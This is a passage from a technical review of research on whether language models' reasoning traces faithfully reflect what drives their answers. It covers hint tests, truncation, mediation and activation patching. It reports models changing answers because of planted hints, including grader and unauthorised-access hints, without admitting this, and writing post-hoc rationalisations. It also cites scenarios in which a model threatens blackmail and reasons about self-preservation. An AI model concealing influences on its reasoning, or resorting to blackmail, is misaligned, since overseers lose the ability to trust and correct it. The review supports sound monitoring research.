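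| Kind of hint | What it tells the model | Influenced cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt contain this answer as the key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
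| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unethical | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

Kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond chance, with 0 for no more than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed in 56.5 percent of cases. But the pipeline found an acknowledgment in 97 percent of the traces and Sonnet in 54 percent, so they would have agreed in about 53.7 percent of cases even if their verdicts had been unrelated. Kappa divides the excess agreement by the largest possible excess:

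(56.5 − 53.7) / (100 − 53.7) = 0.06

On these hints, only the pipeline found an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and only Sonnet found one in 2 cases.

Two classifiers can also produce similar rates while disagreeing about many individual traces. For grader hints, their rates differed by 2.9 percentage points, but they disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases. The disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

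The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 with the pipeline, at 98.9 percent, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth with the pipeline and third with Sonnet. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

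Young attributes most of the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". In one of his examples, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then that it has carefully analysed the chemistry and also arrives at B. This matches the text patterns for acknowledgment because the trace mentions the professor. Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning the trace depends on it to reach the answer, and classified the professor as incidental.

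Both verdicts are defensible, but Sonnet's assumes that the model reached B independently, as the trace states. This is probably false, because the case is in the sample only because the model gave a different answer without the professor's opinion. The trace does not explain why the answer changed, so "not acknowledged" is a fair description. Still, a reader learns from it that the prompt contained a professor's opinion and can take that into account.

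The pipeline is harder to interpret than either standard on its own because it accepts a trace if either the trace matches a text pattern or the three language models classify it as dependent on the hint. Those three models received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and for most of the 12 models tested, the median trace was longer.

The same gap between mentioning a hint and admitting its influence appears in Zaman and Srivastava's data. When Qwen-3-32B answered science questions with the professor's hint, their judge found no acknowledgment in 55 of 84 influenced cases. But all of the model's traces on these questions contained hint-related words, which they note when explaining why they left it out of another experiment.

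Their judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, was also unreliable. Against human readings of 100 traces, they report an accuracy of 80 percent, a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. These figures imply that the human readers found 16 acknowledgments and the judge found 14, with only 5 in common. The judge's overall rate was therefore close to the human readers' rate, even though 9 of the 14 traces it counted were wrong.

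A judge based on GPT-4o did better on individual traces, with an accuracy of 87 percent and a precision of 80 percent. By the same arithmetic, it found only 5 acknowledgments, 4 of them correct, so it would have put the rate at 5 percent, while the human readers put it at 16 percent. A more accurate judge can give a worse estimate of the rate if most of its errors are in the same direction.

### The trace and the final answer

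Reasoning models write a trace and then a separate final answer for the user. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched the traces and final answers for keywords associated with each hint. The keywords appeared in about 87.5 percent of traces and 28.6 percent of final answers, averaged over the 12 models.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the trace with the final answer in each of 10,506 influenced cases from nearly the same data. The keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent and only in the final answer in 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, using a keyword in 93.0 percent of its traces and in none of its 819 final answers.

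Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it may also count acknowledgments that are not there. The keywords for the consistency hint include "consistent", and those for the metadata hint include "source". A long trace could easily contain either word without acknowledging the hint, while a short final answer is less likely to.

The professor's hint has more distinctive keywords ("professor", "expert" and "authority"). For that hint, the share of cases with keywords only in the trace falls to 38.7 percent, and 58.8 percent have them in both texts. The gap is probably real, but the overall figure may exaggerate it. A hint-acknowledgment rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two texts the judge read.

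### Omitted or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the pessimistic results they go on to criticise. They tested three small models that are not specialised for reasoning. The hints were the professor's opinion, metadata tags containing the answer, and a black square next to the suggested option, shown after worked examples in which black squares marked the correct answers. In every setting, roughly 80 percent or more of the cases influenced by the hint contained no acknowledgment of it.

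They object to calling all these traces unfaithful, since any short narrative must leave something out. They suggest that, in practice, an explanation is detailed enough if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. A trace can meet this standard without mentioning the hint. They also note that other tests classify many of the same traces as faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava limit the claim in the version of their paper published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They write that they do not consider all traces faithful, and that the absence of hint words alone does not prove that a trace is unfaithful.

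Their objection is about what to call the omission, and an unmentioned hint that changed the answer belongs to the residual under either name. The objection matters more for what a reader may conclude about the rest of the trace. The trace's failure to mention the professor does not show that its argument about the Earth's elliptical orbit had no effect on the answer.

### Asking the same question many times

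Zaman and Srivastava also try to test whether the omissions come from compression. They reason that if a model leaves out the hint because it has to be selective, another trace for the same question may include it, whereas an unfaithful model should keep leaving it out.

They generate 128 traces for each hinted question and keep the *n* traces that lead to the hinted answer. Of these, *c* acknowledge the hint. The chance that a random selection of *k* traces contains at least one acknowledgment is

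1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The average of this over all questions is called *faithful@k*. They calculate it for values of *k* up to 32 and exclude questions with too few influenced traces, so questions on which the hint rarely works drop out.

With the professor's hint, faithful@k for gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, faithful@k barely changed as *k* increased for most models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor's hint is incompleteness.

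But faithful@k rises quickly even if acknowledgments are rare and random. If each trace has a 13 percent chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance of at least one acknowledgment in 16 traces is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89 percent. A reader who sees only one trace has an 87 percent chance of seeing no acknowledgment.

Zaman and Srivastava's single-trace results allow this calculation for their own models. The third column of the table below is calculated by treating each trace as an independent draw with the single-trace rate for its task. Both number columns are averages over three tasks.

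| Model and hint | Acknowledgment rate, one trace | Expected in 16 independent traces | Reported faithful@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it, professor | 19% | 0.96 | Close to 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, professor | 4% | 0.41 | Below 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, professor | 2% | 0.29 | Below 0.5 |
| gemma-3-4b-it, metadata | 0.6% | 0.10 | Little growth |
| gemma-3-4b-it, black squares | 0.5% | 0.07 | Little growth |

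The simple model fits surprisingly well, given that the single-trace rates come from runs without random sampling. Its estimate for gemma with the professor's hint is slightly too high, which would happen if some questions prompt an acknowledgment more often than others.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that faithful@k does not merely pick out lucky traces, because random faithfulness would not produce a steady rise. However, the formula can never fall as *k* grows, so the curve rises if there are any acknowledgments at all. They also argue that random faithfulness would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, perhaps from different starting points. But the growth depends largely on the starting point. With an acknowledgment rate of 19 percent, the curve nearly reaches 1 within 16 traces, while with a rate of 0.6 percent it reaches about 0.1.

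The result for Llama-3.3-70B fits the simple model less well. It acknowledged the metadata hint in about 3 percent of single traces. At that rate, the chance of at least one acknowledgment in 16 independent traces would be roughly 40 percent, yet Zaman and Srivastava report only limited growth. The model's acknowledgments may be concentrated on a few questions, which would partly support their view that a model can acknowledge the hint in some situations and not in others.

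Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In the human check, gpt-oss-20b found an acknowledgment in about 11 percent of the traces that human readers considered silent. If mistakes at that rate were independent, they alone would produce a faithful@16 of 0.84. They cannot be that common for every model and hint, because the judge found almost no acknowledgments of the metadata hint in the small models. But they could account for part of the high figure for gemma.

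The paper's abstract goes further and attributes much apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits. Faithful@k doesn't test this directly because it uses more traces rather than longer ones. Zaman and Srivastava chose this measure because models may stop early even with tokens left, and forcing them to continue could produce unnatural text.

Other evidence on trace length is mixed. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models write longer traces and acknowledge more hints than other models. But Young found no consistent relationship between trace length and acknowledgment among the 12 reasoning models he tested. For example, GPT-OSS-120B had a median trace of 951 tokens and an acknowledgment rate of 84.9 percent, while OLMo-3-7B had a median of 3,818 tokens and a rate of 56.9 percent. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that traces without an acknowledgment tended to be longer.

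Faithful@k may still be useful to someone who can run the same prompt many times. One trace that mentions the professor can alert a reader to an influence that was also present in the traces that don't, but it doesn't make any of those other traces more informative.

### Every case counts as one

A hint-acknowledgment rate measures how often a model reports one cause that the researcher already knows about. A trace that acknowledges the professor's influence gets full credit even if it omits every other influence on the answer. The rate also varies with the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The rate for one planted hint therefore can't represent the rates for all the influences in an ordinary prompt.

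The rate also doesn't measure how strongly the hint affected the answer. Suppose a hint raises the probability of B from 49 to 51 percent on one question and from 2 to 98 percent on another. If the model always picks its most probable answer, and B becomes that answer both times, the two cases count equally. On a third question, the hint might raise the probability of B from 2 to 45 percent while C stays ahead. This case is excluded from the calculation, even though the effect is far larger than on the first question.

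The acknowledgment rate also doesn't reflect how often a hint works. On ARC-Easy, a set of 2,376 school science questions, the black squares changed gemma-3-4b-it's answer to the hinted option 69 times, and Zaman and Srivastava's judge found no acknowledgment in any of them. The professor's hint changed the answer 1,427 times, and the judge found an acknowledgment in 17 percent of those cases. The professor's hint had the higher acknowledgment rate, but it left 1,181 changed answers unacknowledged, compared with 69 for the black squares.

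## Tests that cut or alter the reasoning text

To test whether a model used its reasoning trace to reach its answer, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes too. A hint-acknowledgment rate doesn't show this, and it requires a planted hint, whereas these tests also work on ordinary questions.

### Cuts, mistakes, dots and paraphrases

The main tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In these tests, a 175-billion-parameter assistant model wrote a trace of about four sentences before answering each multiple-choice question. The questions came from eight datasets.

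In the truncation test, researchers cut the trace after each sentence and have the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the whole trace, the answer was probably settled before the remaining sentences. In the mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its trace, or it may have corrected the error.

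Both tests produce a curve showing how often the model still gives its original answer, plotted against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake. Lanham and colleagues summarise it by the area over the curve, which is the average gap between the curve and 100 percent. Suppose a model gives its original answer 40, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent of the time after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. If straight lines join these points, the average gap is 30 percentage points, and the area is 0.30. A larger area means the answer depended more on the trace, or depended on it until later in the trace.

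| Dataset | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
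| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The areas vary widely and are largely unrelated to how much the trace improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point but often changed the answer.

The mistake test gives a larger area on every dataset. A false sentence can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without a trace, so a changed answer shows that the trace affects the answer but not that the model needs a trace to answer correctly. Some answers may also have changed only because the model rewrote the rest of the trace with random sampling.

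The filler test checks whether a trace helps merely because a longer text gives the model more passes in which to compute. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the traces with strings of dots, accuracy did not rise, however long the string was. This makes it unlikely that extra computing time alone explains the benefit of a trace. The model could still do unstated computation while it writes meaningful words.

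In the paraphrase test, a second model reworded the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, so the trace's benefit probably doesn't come from information hidden in the exact wording. But a paraphrase usually keeps the numbers, so a model that added ten to every number before recording it, like one of the Catalan-number programs described earlier, could still pass this test.

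Larger models generally depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, dependence decreased with model size and increased with problem difficulty. These results fit Lanham and colleagues' hypothesis that a model depends less on a trace when it can answer the question without one.

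### Where the answer settles

In the much longer traces of reasoning models, truncation can locate the sentence where the answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning section and added a phrase that forced the model to answer at once. They measured the model's confidence after *i* sentences, p_i, as the probability of the answer's first token. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that brings the largest increase in confidence, p_i − p_(i−1).

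Every trace has a largest increase, so this definition alone doesn't show that answers settle suddenly. Better evidence is that in 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family. Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often settled on its answer after 13 to 23 percent of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Scalena and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect the boundary while the model was writing. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, stopping at the detected boundary would have cut token use by a median of 35 percent for gpt-oss-20b, 55 percent for the Gemma model and 48 percent for Qwen3-14B. The Qwen probe rarely stopped too early on MATH-500, so that model's boundary was usually near or before the middle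 of the trace. On three other datasets, the reduction for Qwen ranged from 13 to 55 percent.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters less. They changed numbers by up to 5 in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Altering 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they altered the same share after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

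This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model couldn't use the later text to recover the right value, but when they altered the later numbers, they left the sound reasoning before the boundary in place. The 72 percent figure also means that errors in the later text changed 28 percent of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with Scalena and colleagues' view that this text has little or no effect.

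In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer partway through its trace. They forced the model to answer, read its internal activity with a probe, and gave the text so far to another model, called a monitor, which could reply that no answer was evident yet. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions, forced answers and the probe were accurate from early on, well before the monitor could identify the answer. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. In one example, the probe was already that confident when the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order". The model then went through all four options three times.

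On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three predictions improved at about the same rate. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model seems to write part of its trace after the answer is available, even on hard questions. Because the measure compares only rates, it would be zero if the monitor's accuracy stayed below the probe's by the same amount throughout.

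Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. These findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without a trace. Those are the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most reasoning after the fact.

Text written after the answer has settled is occasionally still useful. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence on MMLU, they saved 68 percent of the tokens but lost 3 percent of the original accuracy. Forcing an answer shows only what the model would answer if interrupted. Scalena and colleagues note that the phrase used to force an answer may push the model to commit to one it would otherwise have kept questioning.

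### Scores for single steps

Truncation shows when an answer settles, but it gives only a rough idea of how much each step contributed. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, remove everything after it and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct answer disappears. They start from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The margin LD is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, divided by a constant S that represents the typical spread of the model's logits. Their score, *normalized logit difference decay*, is

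NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. When the clean margin is positive, a score above 100 means the model now ranks another token above the correct answer. A negative score means the corruption increased the correct answer's margin.

Dividing by the clean margin makes the scores comparable between models, to the extent that they are comparable. Ye and colleagues introduce S for this purpose, but S divides every term in the formula, so it cancels out.

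The experiments tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples per task. Dyck-n involves predicting the next closing bracket in a sequence, PrOntoQA requires deductions about made-up categories, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. A typical corruption changes "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32".

On GSM8K, the average score was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 97 for Llama-3.1-8B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, the tables give 84 for the DeepSeek model and 21 for Llama, though one passage in the text swaps the two scores. Gemma scored −52 on PrOntoQA while answering 99 percent of the questions correctly, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning there was a rationalisation. But the corrupted traces were also shorter, so the shortening itself may have raised Gemma's confidence.

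The paper's main finding is a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85 percent of the chain, after which steps have little or negative effect on the answer. The horizon is the step, excluding the first, whose corruption has the largest average effect. This definition guarantees that later steps have smaller average effects than the horizon step, but not that their effects are small.

The range of 70 to 85 percent also fits the reported results poorly. The horizons fall between 63 and 100 percent of the chain, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task are within the stated range. For two models on PrOntoQA, the horizon is step 16 of 16, which leaves no later steps. The truncation results suggest that late steps may often matter less, but these figures don't support a fixed point at which this happens.

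A trace also has internal structure, since one step may affect the answer only by leading to another. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the effects of each step on all later ones. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the output into units, such as sentences, and uses one linear structural equation for each output unit *t*:

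log-probability of unit t = γ_t + Σ α_(s,t) · [prompt unit s is present] + Σ β_(r,t) · [earlier output unit r is present] + u_t

Each bracket equals 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if the researchers removed it. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, γ_t is a baseline and u_t covers everything else. To estimate the scores, Wei and colleagues remove one unit at a time, have the model recalculate the probability of the later text and fit the equations by regression. They average the log-probability over the tokens in each unit so that long units don't count for more. The model doesn't generate new text, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of units.

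With one removal per unit and no penalty on large coefficients, each regression coefficient is just the drop in log-probability when that unit is missing.

To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. It fell further with AttriCoT's rankings than with those of Thought Anchors, an earlier method, in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. AttriCoT has an advantage here because the evaluation uses the same kind of removal and the same log-probabilities as the method itself.

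The scores also suggest that models return to the prompt. The prompt's importance relative to earlier steps tended to fall at first, then rise again in the middle or later part of the output. Wei and colleagues interpret this as the model checking its answer against the question.

### Traces that fail the hint test

Zaman and Srivastava applied two further tests to traces that never acknowledged the hint, which a hint test would count as unfaithful. In their version of the filler test, they left the hint in the prompt and replaced the trace with a single "...". They counted the trace as faithful if the model then stopped giving the hinted answer. With the professor's hint, roughly 20 to 40 percent of Llama-3.2-3B's traces passed, depending on the dataset. The rates for the other two models were mostly below 20 percent. Llama-3-8B's results are harder to interpret because many of its traces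 were empty, and Zaman and Srivastava excluded those.

The other test, Tutek and colleagues' step unlearning, changes the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to unlearn one reasoning step while limiting other changes to its behaviour, then have it answer without writing a trace. If unlearning any single step changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful. At least half of Llama-3.2-3B's usable traces passed on every dataset and with every type of hint. The rates for gemma-3-4b-it were consistently lower.

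A trace is usable for step unlearning only if the model gives the same answer with and without it. A trace passes the filler test if replacing it with dots changes the answer. Because replacing a trace with dots is almost the same as leaving it out, few traces should be able to pass both tests. If 30 percent of the traces passed the filler test and half of the other 70 percent passed step unlearning, about 65 percent would pass at least one of the tests.

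Calling all 65 percent faithful in the same sense would be misleading. When a trace passes the filler test, the hint in the prompt was not enough to produce the answer without the text. This is fairly good evidence that the hint worked partly through the trace, even though the trace never mentioned it.

Step unlearning provides weaker evidence about the text, because the model answers without reading any reasoning text. A pass suggests that the model's answer relied on knowledge related to the step. A trace may also pass by accident, since unlearning only one of its steps has to change the answer. If unlearning a step had a 13 percent chance of changing the answer for unrelated reasons, about half of five-step traces would pass.

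### Text the model would not have written

An edited trace may contain sentences that the model would never have produced at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters, using scenarios in which a reasoning model can threaten to expose private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage the threat, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, taken from a different model, or taken from the same model's traces in another context. For comparison, they had the model continue its own trace many times from the same point and selected continuations with the intended meaning.

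Most of the handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had almost no effect. The model's own continuations had much larger effects, and some eliminated the threats. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the inserted sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11 percent of the model's own. A small effect may therefore occur because the inserted sentence was out of place, even if the model's usual reasoning has a strong influence. The comparison is imperfect because the model's continuations may differ from the handwritten sentences in ways other than how natural they are.

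Unnatural text can also make a model seem more dependent on its trace than it is. In Lanham and colleagues' filler test, accuracy on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA fell slightly as the strings of dots grew longer, perhaps because such text was rare in the model's training data. If an answer changes when dots replace the trace, the cause may be the missing reasoning or the dots themselves.

### Answers with more than one support

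An edit may also have little effect because what remains is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose two sentences in a trace each give the number of eggs as 30. The log-probability of the correct answer is −0.1 if at least one of these sentences is present and −3.1 if both are missing. Removing them one at a time, as AttriCoT does by default, gives each sentence a score of zero, although removing both lowers the log-probability by 3. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the limits of linear equations and single removals. They also tried a version that removes some pairs of units, but it usually performed only slightly better.

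Ye and colleagues note that their score has a similar weakness. A low score at one step can mean either that the model relies little on that step or that the earlier steps already contained enough to reach the answer.

When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence from a model's reasoning and had the model continue, the same idea often reappeared later. They resampled until it no longer did, and called the number of attempts the sentence's *resilience*. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly affected the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect once their content was completely gone. All types of sentence had roughly similar importance under a simpler measure that allowed removed ideas to return.

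In a hint test, the prompt can support the answer alongside the reasoning trace. Suppose the prompt includes a professor's hint that the answer is B, and the model still answers B after dots replace its argument about the Earth's elliptical orbit. The hint was enough to produce B without the argument, but the model may still have relied on the argument in the original run, when both were available. A low score on the filler test therefore can't distinguish a hint that bypassed the trace from one that affected the answer both directly and through the trace. To separate these cases, researchers need to keep the trace fixed and remove the hint from the prompt.

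## Estimating how much influence bypasses the trace

Suppose researchers keep the trace about the Earth's elliptical orbit but delete the professor's line from the prompt. If the model then answers C again, the trace alone was not enough to produce B, so the hint must also have influenced the answer by another route.

This test treats the trace as a *mediator*, a variable through which one thing affects another. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the quantities that researchers now use to separate the influence that passes through a mediator from the rest. (The paper first appeared in 2001 and builds on earlier work by Robins and Greenland.)

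### Four versions of one run

The definitions compare the probability of B under four combinations of prompt and trace. The numbers here are invented.

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Original | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Original | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | Hinted | 0.40 |
| With the hint | Hinted | 0.90 |

The model writes the original trace without the hint and bases its reasoning there on the tilt of the Earth's axis. In the hinted trace, it bases its reasoning on the Earth's orbit.

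The *total effect* of the hint is the difference between the last row and the first, 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The *natural direct effect* is the effect of adding the hint while keeping the trace the model would have written without it, 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The *natural indirect effect* is the effect of supplying the hinted trace without the hint, 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.50. The remaining 0.30 is an *interaction*, which appears only when the hint and the hinted trace occur together. For example, the professor's opinion might make the model more likely to accept a weak argument about the orbit.

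Pearl calls these effects natural because the mediator takes a value it would have had anyway. A *controlled* direct effect holds the mediator at a value the researcher chooses. In this example, the controlled direct effect is 0.20 with the original trace and 0.50 with the hinted one.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. To find the drug's natural direct effect, researchers need to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken without the drug. Robins and Greenland pointed out that this would require testing the same patients twice. Researchers can easily measure natural effects in a language model by running both prompts and then combining either prompt with either trace. If the model samples its tokens at random, they also need to average over many traces.

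### Dividing up the interaction

The *bypass share* is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that does not pass through the trace. In the example, the direct effect is 25 percent of the total. Counting the interaction as part of the direct effect raises the bypass share to 62.5 percent, and splitting the interaction evenly gives about 44 percent.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) studies sequences of actions by AI agents. It measures an action's direct effect by changing that action and holding all later ones to what they were in the original run. It defines the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so any remainder is attributed to the mediator. The result still depends on which run is used as the starting point.

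The bypass share in a hint test can depend on which run is the starting point, even when the rule and the four probabilities stay the same. Adding the hint to the unhinted run raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.30, which gives a bypass share of 25 percent. Deleting the hint from the hinted run lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, which gives 62.5 percent.

The lower figure measures how much of the effect would remain if the hint could no longer change the trace, and the higher figure measures how much would disappear if researchers deleted the hint but kept the hinted trace. Someone checking a finished trace probably cares more about the higher figure, because it concerns the trace the model actually wrote.

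The choice matters even more for a patient Pearl describes, who takes aspirin only when treated and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, and the patient's recovery is due entirely to the interaction between the treatment and aspirin. The bypass share could then be 0 or 100 percent, depending on the choice.

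Shares also stop making sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl cites a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which also raises the risk of thrombosis. Similarly, a hint might push a model towards B directly but also prompt it to write a trace that argues against the professor. With a direct effect of +0.30, an indirect effect of −0.20 and no interaction, the total effect would be 0.10 and the bypass share 300 percent.

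The bypass share also depends on the scale. Pearl uses differences but notes that ratios are possible. In the seasons example, using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities would change the two possible bypass shares from 25 and 62.5 percent to 31 and 59 percent.

### Influence through traces that never mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava measured natural direct and indirect effects by swapping prompts and traces in this way. They used traces that didn't mention the hint and calculated the average change in the probability of the hinted option.

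With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for every model on every dataset. A trace can therefore transmit part of the professor's influence without mentioning him.

The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size. For gemma-3-4b-it, the direct effect was significantly larger on two of the three datasets, while for Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on two. The type of hint made a clearer difference, as the direct effect was generally larger when metadata tags contained the answer and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata reveals the answer, so the model can rationalise it afterwards, while the subtler squares leave more for the model to work out in its reasoning.

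This explanation is plausible, but some of the comparisons rest on little data. Many of Llama-3-8B's hinted traces were empty. On the two datasets where the model's indirect effect was larger, Zaman and Srivastava could use only 24 of 175 traces and 16 of 150 for the filler test with the professor's hint. The mediation analysis either excluded the empty traces too, which left very few, or included them, in which case the indirect effect partly measures what happens when an argument for the original answer disappears.

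Some of the traces classed as silent probably did acknowledge the hint. In the check against human readers, about one in eight of the traces in which the judge found no acknowledgment did contain one. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests using only traces without any hint words, and the results barely changed. They don't describe repeating the mediation analysis this way.

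A larger problem is that an indirect effect does not show that the argument in the trace affected the answer. A model could choose B as soon as it reads the hint, write a rationalisation that ends with "so the answer is B", and then copy that B as its final answer. Supplying this trace without the hint would still make B much more likely, so the hint would have a large indirect effect. Zaman and Srivastava note that their models sometimes state an answer within the trace. They conclude that the traces are not purely post-hoc, but their evidence doesn't rule out that the final answer depended only on the letter stated in the trace.

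They also found that the indirect effect was more often the larger of the two effects when they measured the fall in the combined probability of the other options. They conclude that traces can work by suppressing alternatives. But if the options' probabilities always added up to 1, any gain for the hinted option would equal the combined loss for the others, and the two measures would agree. The measures can differ only if the model gives some probability to tokens that are not options. The difference may therefore reflect the answer format more than how the model reasons.

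The two effects alone also do not give a bypass share, because neither formula uses the run with both the hint and the hinted trace. Without that run, we cannot calculate the total effect or tell how large the interaction is.

### Patching the states behind the trace

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) looked for the trace's influence inside the model. They used *activation patching*, which means copying hidden states from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. A *hidden state* is the vector in the residual stream at a given position after a given layer.

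The researchers ran each model on a question with a trace and on the same question without one. At one layer, they replaced the hidden states at the trace's positions with those from the run without the trace. They then measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. Call this drop D_trace. For comparison, they patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace and averaged the drop over several draws, to get D_control. If patching made the answer more likely, they counted the drop as zero. The *CoT Mediation Index* for that layer is

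CMI = max(0, D_trace − D_control) / (D_trace + D_control)

To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues set the index to zero if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and they never let the denominator fall below 0.001. They define *bypass* as 1 − CMI.

If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control patches lower it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.5. If both drops were 2, the index would be 0 and the bypass 100 percent, even though patching the trace made the answer about seven times less likely. Bypass in this sense therefore depends on how much more sensitive the answer is to the trace's positions than to other positions, and is not a share of the prompt's influence.

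The main comparison covers 11 models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps. The index, averaged over all layers, ranged from 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct to 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. In most models, only a few layers had an index above zero, such as the first three in DialoGPT-large and the last three in phi-2. Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082, while phi-4, a model nearly four times its size, averaged 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues think training for reasoning explains this difference.

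The results table lists identical values for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column, including the number of layers. The two models are unrelated, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

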